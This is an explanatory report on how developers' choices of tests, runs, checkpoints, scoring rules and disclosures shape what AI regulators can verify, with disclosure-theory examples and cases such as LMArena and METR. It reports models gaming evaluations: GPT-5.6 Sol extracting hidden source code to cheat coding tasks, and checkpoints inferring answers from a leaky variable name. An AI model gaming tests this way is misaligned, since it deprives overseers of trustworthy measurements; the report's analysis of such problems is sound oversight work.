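# Who chooses the evaluations that AI regulators see, and how selection affects verification

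## What a regulator sees, and the choices behind it

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Developers run many such tests themselves, bring in outside groups for others, and publish some of the results in a "system card" or "model card" when they release a model. That document and whatever else the developer hands over can be most of the evidence a regulator has.

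The verifier is the regulator, auditor or inspectorate that checks a claim, and the tested party is the developer, firm or state that made it. Selection means choosing which tests, runs or results the verifier sees, knowing what they show or are likely to show.

### One test, from design to score

One worry is that a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators can't safely test that by letting people try, so they use substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual steps. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release.

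In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skill, especially of the hands-on knowledge that textbooks leave out, holds novices back. One of its proxies for this skill is a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's warning line of 31%, which is an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

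A number like that depends on choices about runs and checkpoints. A run is one execution of an evaluation on one version of a model with one set of settings. A model's answers vary between attempts, so testers repeat the questions and average the results. SecureBio ran this same virology test at least ten times when it tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its development. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, and it ran its question-and-answer tests on the later one.

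Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% with an extra-high reasoning setting and with the filter that normally blocks biological content switched off. The same test might have produced a different, equally true score with the filter on or with less time to reason.

### Five choices

The developer currently makes most of the decisions about which risks to test, which test to use, which checkpoint and settings to test, who runs and scores the test, and which results to pass on. Any of these decisions can change what a regulator concludes, even if every reported statement is true.

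The choice of which risks to test is the easiest to overlook, because an untested risk has no score. OpenAI rates Astra in a single "biological and chemical" category, yet all ten evaluations that the system card lists for that category concern biology. OpenAI says it puts biological tests first, and uses them as indicators for both kinds of risk, because biological threats are potentially more severe. That is defensible, but it means that OpenAI concludes Astra stays below "Critical", the top level of its scale, without listing any chemistry tests.

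Once a developer has chosen which risk to test, the format of the test can determine whether a new model looks more dangerous than the last. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI used an early variant of the virology test in an easier format, with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder format, in which a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI probably didn't choose the easier one to hide progress. But a reader of the report would have wrongly concluded, from genuine scores, that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

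Even when the set of tests is fixed, a developer can choose which results to report. OpenAI ran four tests on Astra for the novice scenario. On one of them, which asked open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, below the warning line of 54%. If the system card had included only that test, Astra would have looked less capable than a good expert. OpenAI reported all four, counted three as above the line, and treated the model as "High" risk.

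The checkpoint and settings matter because developers train the versions they release to refuse dangerous requests, so a test on such a version measures a mix of ability and reluctance. Developers therefore also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the refusal training. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, count reporting only results obtained with safeguards in place as a form of selective disclosure, since the model may be more dangerous than it looks once somebody finds a way around them. The helpful-only version does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35, while on a test of predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. OpenAI reported both scores for each test and put the higher protein score in its table, where a developer that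 wanted the model to look less dangerous could have put the lower one.

The timing of a test also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the developer's own staff may have used the model for some time, and some of the gravest risks could arise during that internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, "portfolio blindness". A developer keeps many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

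Whoever scores a test has to decide how to count refusals, and in the Astra card that choice determines whether the model scores above or below a warning line. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific built a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, with the warning line at 80%. Astra got 63.33%, or 38 questions. It refused many of the others, and when OpenAI counts refusals as correct, the score becomes 90%, or 54 questions. A third method excludes refused questions. Assuming none of them had earned credit, that would give 38 out of 44, about 86%.

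Leaving refusals out of a score can also make it misleading, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be the easier ones. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about human pathogens while refusing more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio flagged the result with a warning sign.

Astra's three figures on the virology test are 55.78% as scored, 63.11% with refusals counted as correct, and 57.8% from SecureBio, which leaves refusals out. Leaving them out of OpenAI's own run would give roughly 60%, again assuming refusals earned nothing, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gap. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, and the rest is presumably due to some difference in the version, the settings or the way refusals were identified.

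In the opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI did, is a decision about whether to risk overrating the model or missing a real ability, but that the card presents it as ordinary method. OpenAI did publish both scores, so readers can see that there was a choice. Developers also influence tests that others run. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete some of its planned tests of how well Astra can evade monitoring, and it described its testing time as limited. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic gave the institute no access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release.

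Developers also choose what to report alongside their results. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported the biology and chemistry scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro next to those of earlier Gemini models. The chart contained no errors, but it showed only that the new model did somewhat better, which is of little use to a regulator. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

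A developer that has run a test on several checkpoints, with several settings, can likewise send the regulator only one score and describe it accurately. The regulator can notice this only if it knows how many runs there were and how they differed. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against this standard, and none gave full details of elicitation. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was under evaluation, 0.35 for the access and resources the evaluators had, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Reporting may have improved since, but the low scores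 were for details that a reader would need to suspect selection.

### Three questions about a result

People who ask whether they can trust an evaluation often fail to distinguish three questions. Authenticity is whether the stated model produced the stated score on the stated test. It can fail by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Representativeness is whether the disclosed results give a fair picture of all the results. Validity is whether the test actually measures the risk.

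Test records can be complete and genuine without measuring the skill the test was designed to measure. In one of OpenAI's since-retired biology tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was exactly one from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI could have given a regulator genuine records of every run, and they would still have measured something other than biochemical skill.

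Evaluations have deeper validity problems than leaky variable names. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the proxy task is also unable to do the dangerous one, and if evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test setting.

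What follows is mainly about representativeness, which needs separate treatment because the remedies for the other two problems don't fix it. A developer can prove that a score is genuine and still leave others undisclosed, or run a better test twenty times and report one result. There is also a separate body of theory on how much a regulator can infer from results that the tested party picked. The line between representativeness and validity is blurred in one place. Selection occurs when several tests of a risk exist and the developer uses the one likely to give the most favorable result, but if no good test exists, changing who chooses won't help.

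### Why developers choose, and why critics object

Developers have practical reasons to make these decisions themselves. They know how they trained the model and which tools and prompts get the most out of it, and they have the model and the computing power to run it. Much testing is also part of building the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a developer decides on release, most of which takes place inside the company.

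There are also serious reasons for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. A full account of a biological test could help an attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may also be too sensitive to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to publish its evaluations and risk ratings while limiting such hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information.

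Developers do not always choose in their own favour. Counting refusals as successes makes a model look more dangerous. OpenAI also applied its "High" safeguards to Astra as a precaution, though further laboratory studies might change that rating.

Critics object mostly to the incentives. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and Staufer and colleagues cite research from several fields in which firms under evaluation had strong reasons to game audits and influence the reports. Even a defence of model cards, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), concedes that developers may disclose selectively. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to share stress tests that point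 to inadequate safeguards, which are the results a regulator most needs. Outside evaluators reduce the problem but don't remove it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, usually under contracts that the public never sees.

The reasons for developer control don't support all five choices equally well. The developer knows the model and has the computing power, which are reasons for it to run the tests. Some details are hazardous, which is a reason to keep them from the public. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would then attest to them in the published report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes redaction and non-disclosure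 agreements for similar purposes. These reasons give weaker support for letting the developer alone decide which of its runs a regulator hears about. A developer's best reply is probably that many runs are exploratory or broken, like the misconfigured health test, so a regulator who received all of them would need someone to say which ones count, and the person best placed to do that works for the developer.

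## What a selected set of results can prove

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and has a test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. The regulator picks the test itself, runs it once, and the model passes. It can then update its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Safe models that pass make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all cases, and unsafe models that pass make up 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The probability that this model is safe therefore rises from 50% to 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

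Now suppose the developer ran the test five times and sent the regulator one pass. The regulator learns only that the model passed at least once in five attempts. A safe model would do that 99.999% of the time (1 − 0.1⁵) and an unsafe one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so the probability that the model is safe rises only to about 55%. With ten runs it would be 51%, because even an unsafe model would almost always pass at least once.

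In a third version, the regulator knows that the developer ran the test five times and sent every pass it got. The same single pass now means that the other four runs failed. A safe model gets exactly one pass in five runs 0.045% of the time and an unsafe model 36% of the time, so the probability that the model is safe falls to about 0.1%.

The developer's document could be identical in all three versions, and every word of it true. The number of runs matters as much as the results. The same thing happens when the developer has several passes to show:

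| Passes shown | Probability of safety if there were no other runs | Probability of safety if there were five runs and the rest failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 3% |
| 3 | 96% | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

A developer creates the same problem by repeating a test until the model passes. The probability that the model meets the standard being tested is 75% if it first passes on the first attempt, 30% if on the second, and 6% if on the third.

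The 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, and nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for most tests of dangerous capabilities. The example also treats the runs as independent, but five runs of the same questions on the same checkpoint share any flaws in those questions. If the runs always gave the same result, hiding four of them would leave the probability at 75%. Real reruns fall somewhere between independent and identical. Choosing among different tests, prompts or checkpoints probably gives a developer more room to find a favorable result than repeating one test does.

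### The best of many noisy scores

Most evaluations produce a score rather than a pass or a fail, and a developer that reports only the best of several scores inflates its result by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the scores from equally good runs follow a bell curve around the same true mean. The standard deviation measures how far a single score typically falls from that mean. On average, the highest of two scores is about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten about 1.5, the highest of 27 about 2, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. The first few extra runs add most of the inflation.

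On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wanted to reassure a regulator would instead report the lowest score, and the same figures apply downwards. OpenAI used a 322-question virology test on GPT-6 Astra, with a warning line at 31%. If a model had a 33% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the lowest of ten runs would average about 29%. The developer could therefore report a score below the line for a model whose expected score is above it.

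Reporting only the lowest of many reruns can bring a score below a threshold only if the score is already close to it. Astra scored 55.78%, and under the same assumptions even the lowest of a million reruns would average about 42%. The real spread is probably smaller, because a model tends to get some questions right every time and others never. To move a score by 25 points, a developer would have to change the test or its settings.

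The best way to summarize repeated runs also depends on whether their scores differ because of elicitation or luck. If a developer tries ten different prompts and one gets much more out of the model, the highest score is closer to the most the model can do, which is what the regulator wants to know. Averaging it with the nine weaker scores would hide a real ability. If the ten runs are set up identically, the highest score is just the luckiest, and the average is the better figure. A regulator can't tell which case applies from one score with no description of the runs.

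### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists argue that if a regulator assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't see, it can get full disclosure without demanding it. The standard references are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom describes his proof as essentially the same as Grossman's.

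Milgrom imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check them or the law punishes false advertising. The better the product seems, the more the buyer purchases. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as another case of the same game.

Suppose, for example, that AI models have five equally likely grades of safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each developer knows its model's grade, can prove it, and wants the regulator's estimate of it to be as high as possible.

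1. At first the regulator treats a silent developer as average, with a grade of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 gain by proving their grades, so they do.
2. Only grades 1, 2 and 3 are now silent, and their average is 2. Developers with a 3 gain by speaking up.
3. The silent group is down to grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 also disclose.
4. Only grade 1 is left, and the regulator correctly reads silence as a 1.

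Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium of his game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing. The proof requires the buyer to act on any report that bears on the decision. Otherwise the buyer could ignore all reports, the salesman would have no reason to make informative ones, and this could continue indefinitely. If a regulator filed reports without reading them, those reporting to it would likewise have no reason to make their reports informative.

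### How unravelling fails

Milgrom acknowledges that his main assumption is strong. The buyer must be able to verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that others study what happens when the number of pieces of data is random and the buyer can't verify that number.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information to release. For example, suppose that only half of the developers in the five-grade example have tested their models, and that the others can't prove they have no results.

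As before, developers with grades 4 and 5 disclose first. But the silent group now includes all the developers with nothing to report, whose models are average. Once developers with a 3 have also disclosed, the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 2.6. A developer with a 2 would lower the regulator's estimate of its model by proving its grade, so it stays silent, as does one with a 1, and unravelling stops. The estimate of 2.6 is the correct average for the silent group, but the regulator can't separate the untested models from the ones that did badly. This also hurts honest developers with no results, because the regulator rates their models below average.

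The range of results that developers can hide narrows as testing becomes more common. If 90% of developers have results, the regulator's estimate of a silent developer's grade drops to about 1.7, so developers with a 2 disclose and only those with a 1 stay silent. The range also narrows if the regulator can sometimes discover that results exist, even without seeing them. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. In the five-grade example with half the developers tested, a 60% chance of the regulator finding out whether a test took place is enough to make developers with a 2 disclose.

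In these examples, the developer either knows its grade exactly or knows nothing, so the regulator can take any proven grade at face value and only needs to be suspicious of silence. *Modeling skepticism* (2025), a set of lecture slides, makes this point about the earlier disclosure models and contrasts them with a 1994 paper by Shin. In Shin's paper, the manager may know the firm's value only imperfectly. He discloses all the good news and suppresses the bad, so investors also have to discount the news he discloses. AI evaluations are closer to Shin's case, because each run is partial evidence about the model. The 55% in the opening example results from such a discount.

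Disclosure costs also interrupt unravelling. Suppose that proving a grade costs a developer as much as losing 1.2 grades in the regulator's estimate. Developers with grades 4 and 5 still disclose eventually. A developer with a 3 would net 1.8 by disclosing, but the silent group of 1s, 2s and 3s averages 2, so it stays silent. The regulator then can't distinguish this middling model from the bad ones, even though its developer stayed silent only because of the cost. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) gives a theory in which managers who can make verifiable announcements disclose selectively, so being able to prove a result doesn't guarantee that a firm will reveal it.

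### Do AI evaluations meet the conditions?

Unravelling works only if the regulator knows the evidence exists, which is probably the condition that AI evaluations are furthest from meeting. The regulator does know about a few well-known tests. OpenAI reported the virology test for Astra, and if it dropped the test from the next system card, a regulator could reasonably ask why. The same is true of tests that a developer has promised in its published safety framework. But for most runs, the regulator doesn't know how many prompts the developer tried or how many checkpoints it tested. When the developer reports nothing, the regulator can't tell whether the results were bad or there were none.

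The parties also need to agree on what counts as good news. Milgrom's salesman always wants the buyer to think more highly of the product. An AI developer's customers like high scores, but some high scores worry regulators. If a system card omits a hacking test, the score may have been alarmingly high or embarrassingly low, and the regulator doesn't know which to assume.

Developers' worries about revealing hazards and trade secrets are legitimate, but they apply mainly to publication. Sending results to a regulator in confidence is much less risky, as long as the regulator can keep them secure. These worries therefore explain gaps in a public system card better than they explain gaps in a confidential file.

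A regulator that knew a result was missing would also need the power to act on its suspicion. When a seller withholds information, Milgrom's buyer can buy less. But a regulator that must show positive evidence of danger before it can restrict a model may draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence and still be unable to act on it. The developer then loses nothing by staying silent.

Regulators also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman always reports the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden observation is no better than the worst of those shown. A regulator that reads ten results from a developer with hundreds could likewise assume that the rest are no more reassuring than the worst of the ten, but it would still need to know roughly how many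 others there are.

Economists' confidence in voluntary disclosure therefore applies only partly to AI. Disclosure works best when the whole industry runs a named test, everyone agrees whether higher or lower scores are better, and a regulator can penalise a missing result. It works badly when developers can choose which runs of that test to report.

### Which piece of evidence to ask for

A regulator that has time to check only one item can choose which one, pick at random, or let the developer choose. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, work out which is best. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a candidate only if he did well on average in two earlier jobs, but has time to call only one of his former bosses. The candidate knows how he did in both jobs and wants to be hired either way. The employer announces in advance a rule for choosing which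 boss to call, based on what the candidate says, and for deciding whether to hire him. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule with the lowest chance of a wrong decision.

Glazer and Rubinstein's first worked case has two features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Every combination is equally likely, and the listener wants to accept only if the values add up to at least 1. Suppose the features are a developer's scores for two safeguards, and the listener is a regulator. If the regulator always checks the first score and approves when it is at least 1/2, it makes a mistake 1/4 of the time. They show that the regulator does better to let the developer pick which score to prove, and to approve if that score is at least 2/3. This reduces the error rate to 1/6, the lowest any rule can achieve.

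A regulator has to set a higher bar for evidence the developer chooses than for evidence it chooses itself. If it let the developer choose but kept the bar at 1/2, it would still be wrong 1/4 of the time, and all of its mistakes would be approvals of models it should have rejected. Only half of its mistakes were of that kind with the fixed check.

The developer's choice helps in this case because a strong score on one safeguard can make up for a weak score on the other. For two features with equally likely values, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the rule needs no randomness if a higher value is always a better sign and a mixture of two unacceptable profiles is also unacceptable. Both conditions hold when profiles are judged by their total score.

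Safety decisions often break the second condition. A regulator may want to approve a model only if its biological risk and its hacking risk are both low, and a very low biological risk doesn't make up for a high hacking risk. Suppose each risk is either low or high, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the developer picks which risk to prove low, every model with one low risk and one high risk is approved, and the regulator is wrong half the time. If the developer has to make a claim about both risks and the regulator then checks one at random, the regulator catches each of those models half the time and is wrong a quarter of the time overall.

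Random checks also outperform fixed rules in some less obvious cases. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are three features, each good or bad, and the listener wants to accept if at least two are good. Under the best rule, the speaker names two good features and the listener checks one of them at random. This rule fails 3/16 of the time, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness. In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. The judge can't learn from one testimony alone whether the two conflict. But if the lawyer must first commit to an account of both, a random check can expose a false account. With ten possible versions of each testimony, the random check is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 9% for the best fixed rule that the paper gives.

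A single check limits how accurate any approval rule can be. Suppose one model deserves approval and two don't, and each bad model matches the good one on one feature and differs on the other. A developer can present either bad model as the good one, and the regulator will catch this only by checking the feature where they differ. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the chances of a mistake on these three models must add up to at least 1, whatever the rule. They also show that, with two features, the best rule is never wrong more than 1/3 of the time.

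The model is harsher than real regulation in one respect. The listener can refuse a request but can't punish a lie, so every undeserving speaker claims to be deserving. A regulator that can fine a developer for a false claim gets more from random checks than these figures suggest, because some developers would tell the truth to avoid being caught. The model is more generous in another respect, because its single check always reveals the true value, while a real evaluation gives a noisy score.

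### When a chosen result is worth more than a random one

A result chosen by a developer need not be less informative than a random one, though people who object to any developer-chosen evidence usually assume that it must be. The proof is the best theoretical defence that developers have. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees *n* results drawn at random with one who sees the *n* highest of a larger number *k*. The second evaluator knows *k* and knows that the results are the highest.

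In the simplest version, *n* is 1, and each score is the true quality of the thing tested plus random noise. Because the evaluator knows *k*, it can subtract the average inflation. If it knows that a score is the best of ten and the noise follows a bell curve, it subtracts about 1.5 standard deviations. The remaining error depends on how widely best-of-ten scores scatter. With bell-curve noise, their standard deviation is about 0.59 times that of a single random score, which makes a best-of-ten score about as precise as the average of three random scores.

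An evaluator who sees only the best score still learns something about the others. If the best of ten runs scored 60, the other nine scored 60 or less.

The result depends on the shape of the noise. Bell-curve noise has a thin upper tail, so the top scores bunch together. With exponential noise, which has a long upper tail, the top score is often a fluke, and flukes vary a lot in size. The best of ten therefore scatters about 1.24 times as widely as a single score, so selection makes the evidence worse.

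Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for when selecting the highest of more results helps the evaluator. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the noise is at most *x*, so that the highest of *k* draws has the distribution *F*(*x*)ᵏ. A larger *k* helps the evaluator if the logarithm of −log *F* is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and hurts if it is convex. The Gumbel distribution is the dividing case. Picking the highest of *k* then shifts the distribution of scores up by log *k* without changing its shape, so an evaluator who knows *k* neither gains nor loses. With bell-curve noise, the evaluator can infer the true quality from a single selected score as precisely as desired if *k* is large enough. The result also holds in reverse for developers that report their lowest scores, as they might on a test of dangerous capabilities.

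Some examiners already use selection in this way. Candidates in the *agrégation*, the French competition for teaching posts, draw two subjects at random and present the one they prefer. Di Tillio and colleagues treat this as a case where the candidate's choice can make the exam more or less informative, depending on the noise.

They also show that an evaluator may gain by refusing to read every result. If reading each result takes resources, an evaluator that reads them all lets the other side decide how much the evaluator spends. If it commits to reading only one, the other side has a reason to run many tests and send the best result. When tests take few resources to run and the noise is of the right kind, the evaluator gets better information and spends less. A small regulator facing a developer with a great deal of computing power might find this attractive.

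It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Run-to-run noise in a score averaged over hundreds of questions is probably close to a bell curve, which favours the developers' side, but several other conditions are doubtful.

The theorem does not cover pass-or-fail results, because its proof requires noise that varies smoothly. In the opening example, selection clearly does harm. A regulator that approves a model on one random pass is wrong 20% of the time. The error rate rises to 42% if the developer picked that pass from five runs, and falls to 6% if the regulator sees all five runs and approves only when at least four are passes.

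The theorem also requires all *k* draws to come from the same distribution. Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge that examiners find it hard to write equally difficult questions, but they assume equal difficulty anyway. A developer choosing among different tests can pick the easiest, so the chosen score reflects the test's difficulty as much as the model's ability. The argument is therefore much stronger for reruns of one test than for a choice among tests.

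The effect of selection also depends on its kind. A developer may suppress every result below a fixed bar, so that the regulator sees only the scores that clear it and cannot tell from them how many others failed. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation and show that it harms the evaluator even when the noise follows a bell curve, a case in which picking the best of *k* results helps.

The most serious difficulty is that the evaluator has to know *k*. Di Tillio and colleagues say their favourable results still hold if the evaluator is slightly uncertain about *k*, but greater uncertainty tends to harm the evaluator. They add that nobody has yet worked out the general effect. A regulator that can't tell a single run from the best of 100 doesn't know whether to subtract nothing or 2.5 standard deviations, and an error of that size easily outweighs the gain in precision. If the regulator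 doesn't suspect any selection, a developer with enough runs can get almost any model approved.

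## Selective reporting in AI evaluations

Proving that a developer picked its best results to report is hard, because someone has to see the results it left out. Most published evidence does not prove this. Some of it shows only that a developer had the chance to pick, and much of it shows only that a report lacks the details a reader would need to tell whether the developer did. The strongest case concerns Meta, which tested dozens of model versions on public leaderboards in early 2025.

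### Many versions, one published score

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by user votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for estimating skill from head-to-head contests. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them. Developers can enter unreleased versions under aliases, but LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models.

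Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. To count the private entries, they collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which developer each alias belonged to. They found 27 versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. LMArena's reply disputes many of the paper's claims but not the count of 27. The abstract of the paper's conference version keeps the number but attributes the versions to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

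The researchers couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they know that Meta had 27 chances to find a high score, but not how much it gained or whether it released the top scorer. They estimated the possible gain by simulating a family of versions whose scores average 1,200. The best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above that average. A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points from only 10 versions, which is probably left over from an earlier draft.

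LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. In LMArena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new users vote.

The two estimates differ mainly in the assumed spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies about 5. The two sides also seem to be counting different things. Some versions of a model score higher through luck and others because they are better, and new votes correct only for the luck. LMArena considers it a benefit that developers can find the better versions, which seems reasonable if the developer then releases the version it tested.

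The researchers also ran a small experiment on the live site. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answers that the margins of error, about 21 points either way, overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by entering several copies and keeping the highest score. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average until new votes came in. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

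LMArena denies that it favoured large companies. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. It also promised that when a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. This should correct scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't address developers who enter one version and release a different one to the public.

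The Decoder reports that, after criticism from users, Meta acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the leaderboard. The ordinary version, Maverick, scored much lower when Meta submitted it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's admission and LeCun's account are good evidence of selection. However, these scores were meant to impress customers, and a developer that wants to reassure a regulator would hide different results.

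### Was the tested version the released one?

Some safety tests are run on the final version of a model and others on earlier versions, so the record is more mixed than suspicious. According to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Anthropic ran the final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. OpenAI gave outside testers the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on two earlier checkpoints. Outside testers may also have no time to repeat their work if the model changes. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, SecureBio said it had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

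The gap is larger when a developer tests a model and then sells an agent, which is a model with tools and permission to act on a user's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only four had their own system cards. Few of the evaluations it found covered the whole agent rather than the model inside it. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results. A regulator reading a model's safety scores would know little about such an agent. The survey gives no evidence that developers tested the agents and hid bad results, and they may not have tested them.

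### One set of answers, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

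METR had to decide how to count those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Each scoring rule is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding the exploit may itself take skill.

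METR published all three and said it considered none of them robust. Its usual rule predated its test of Sol, so readers know that METR didn't adopt the rule to get 11.3 hours. There is no sign that anyone hid anything, but the example shows how much a scoring choice can change a result.

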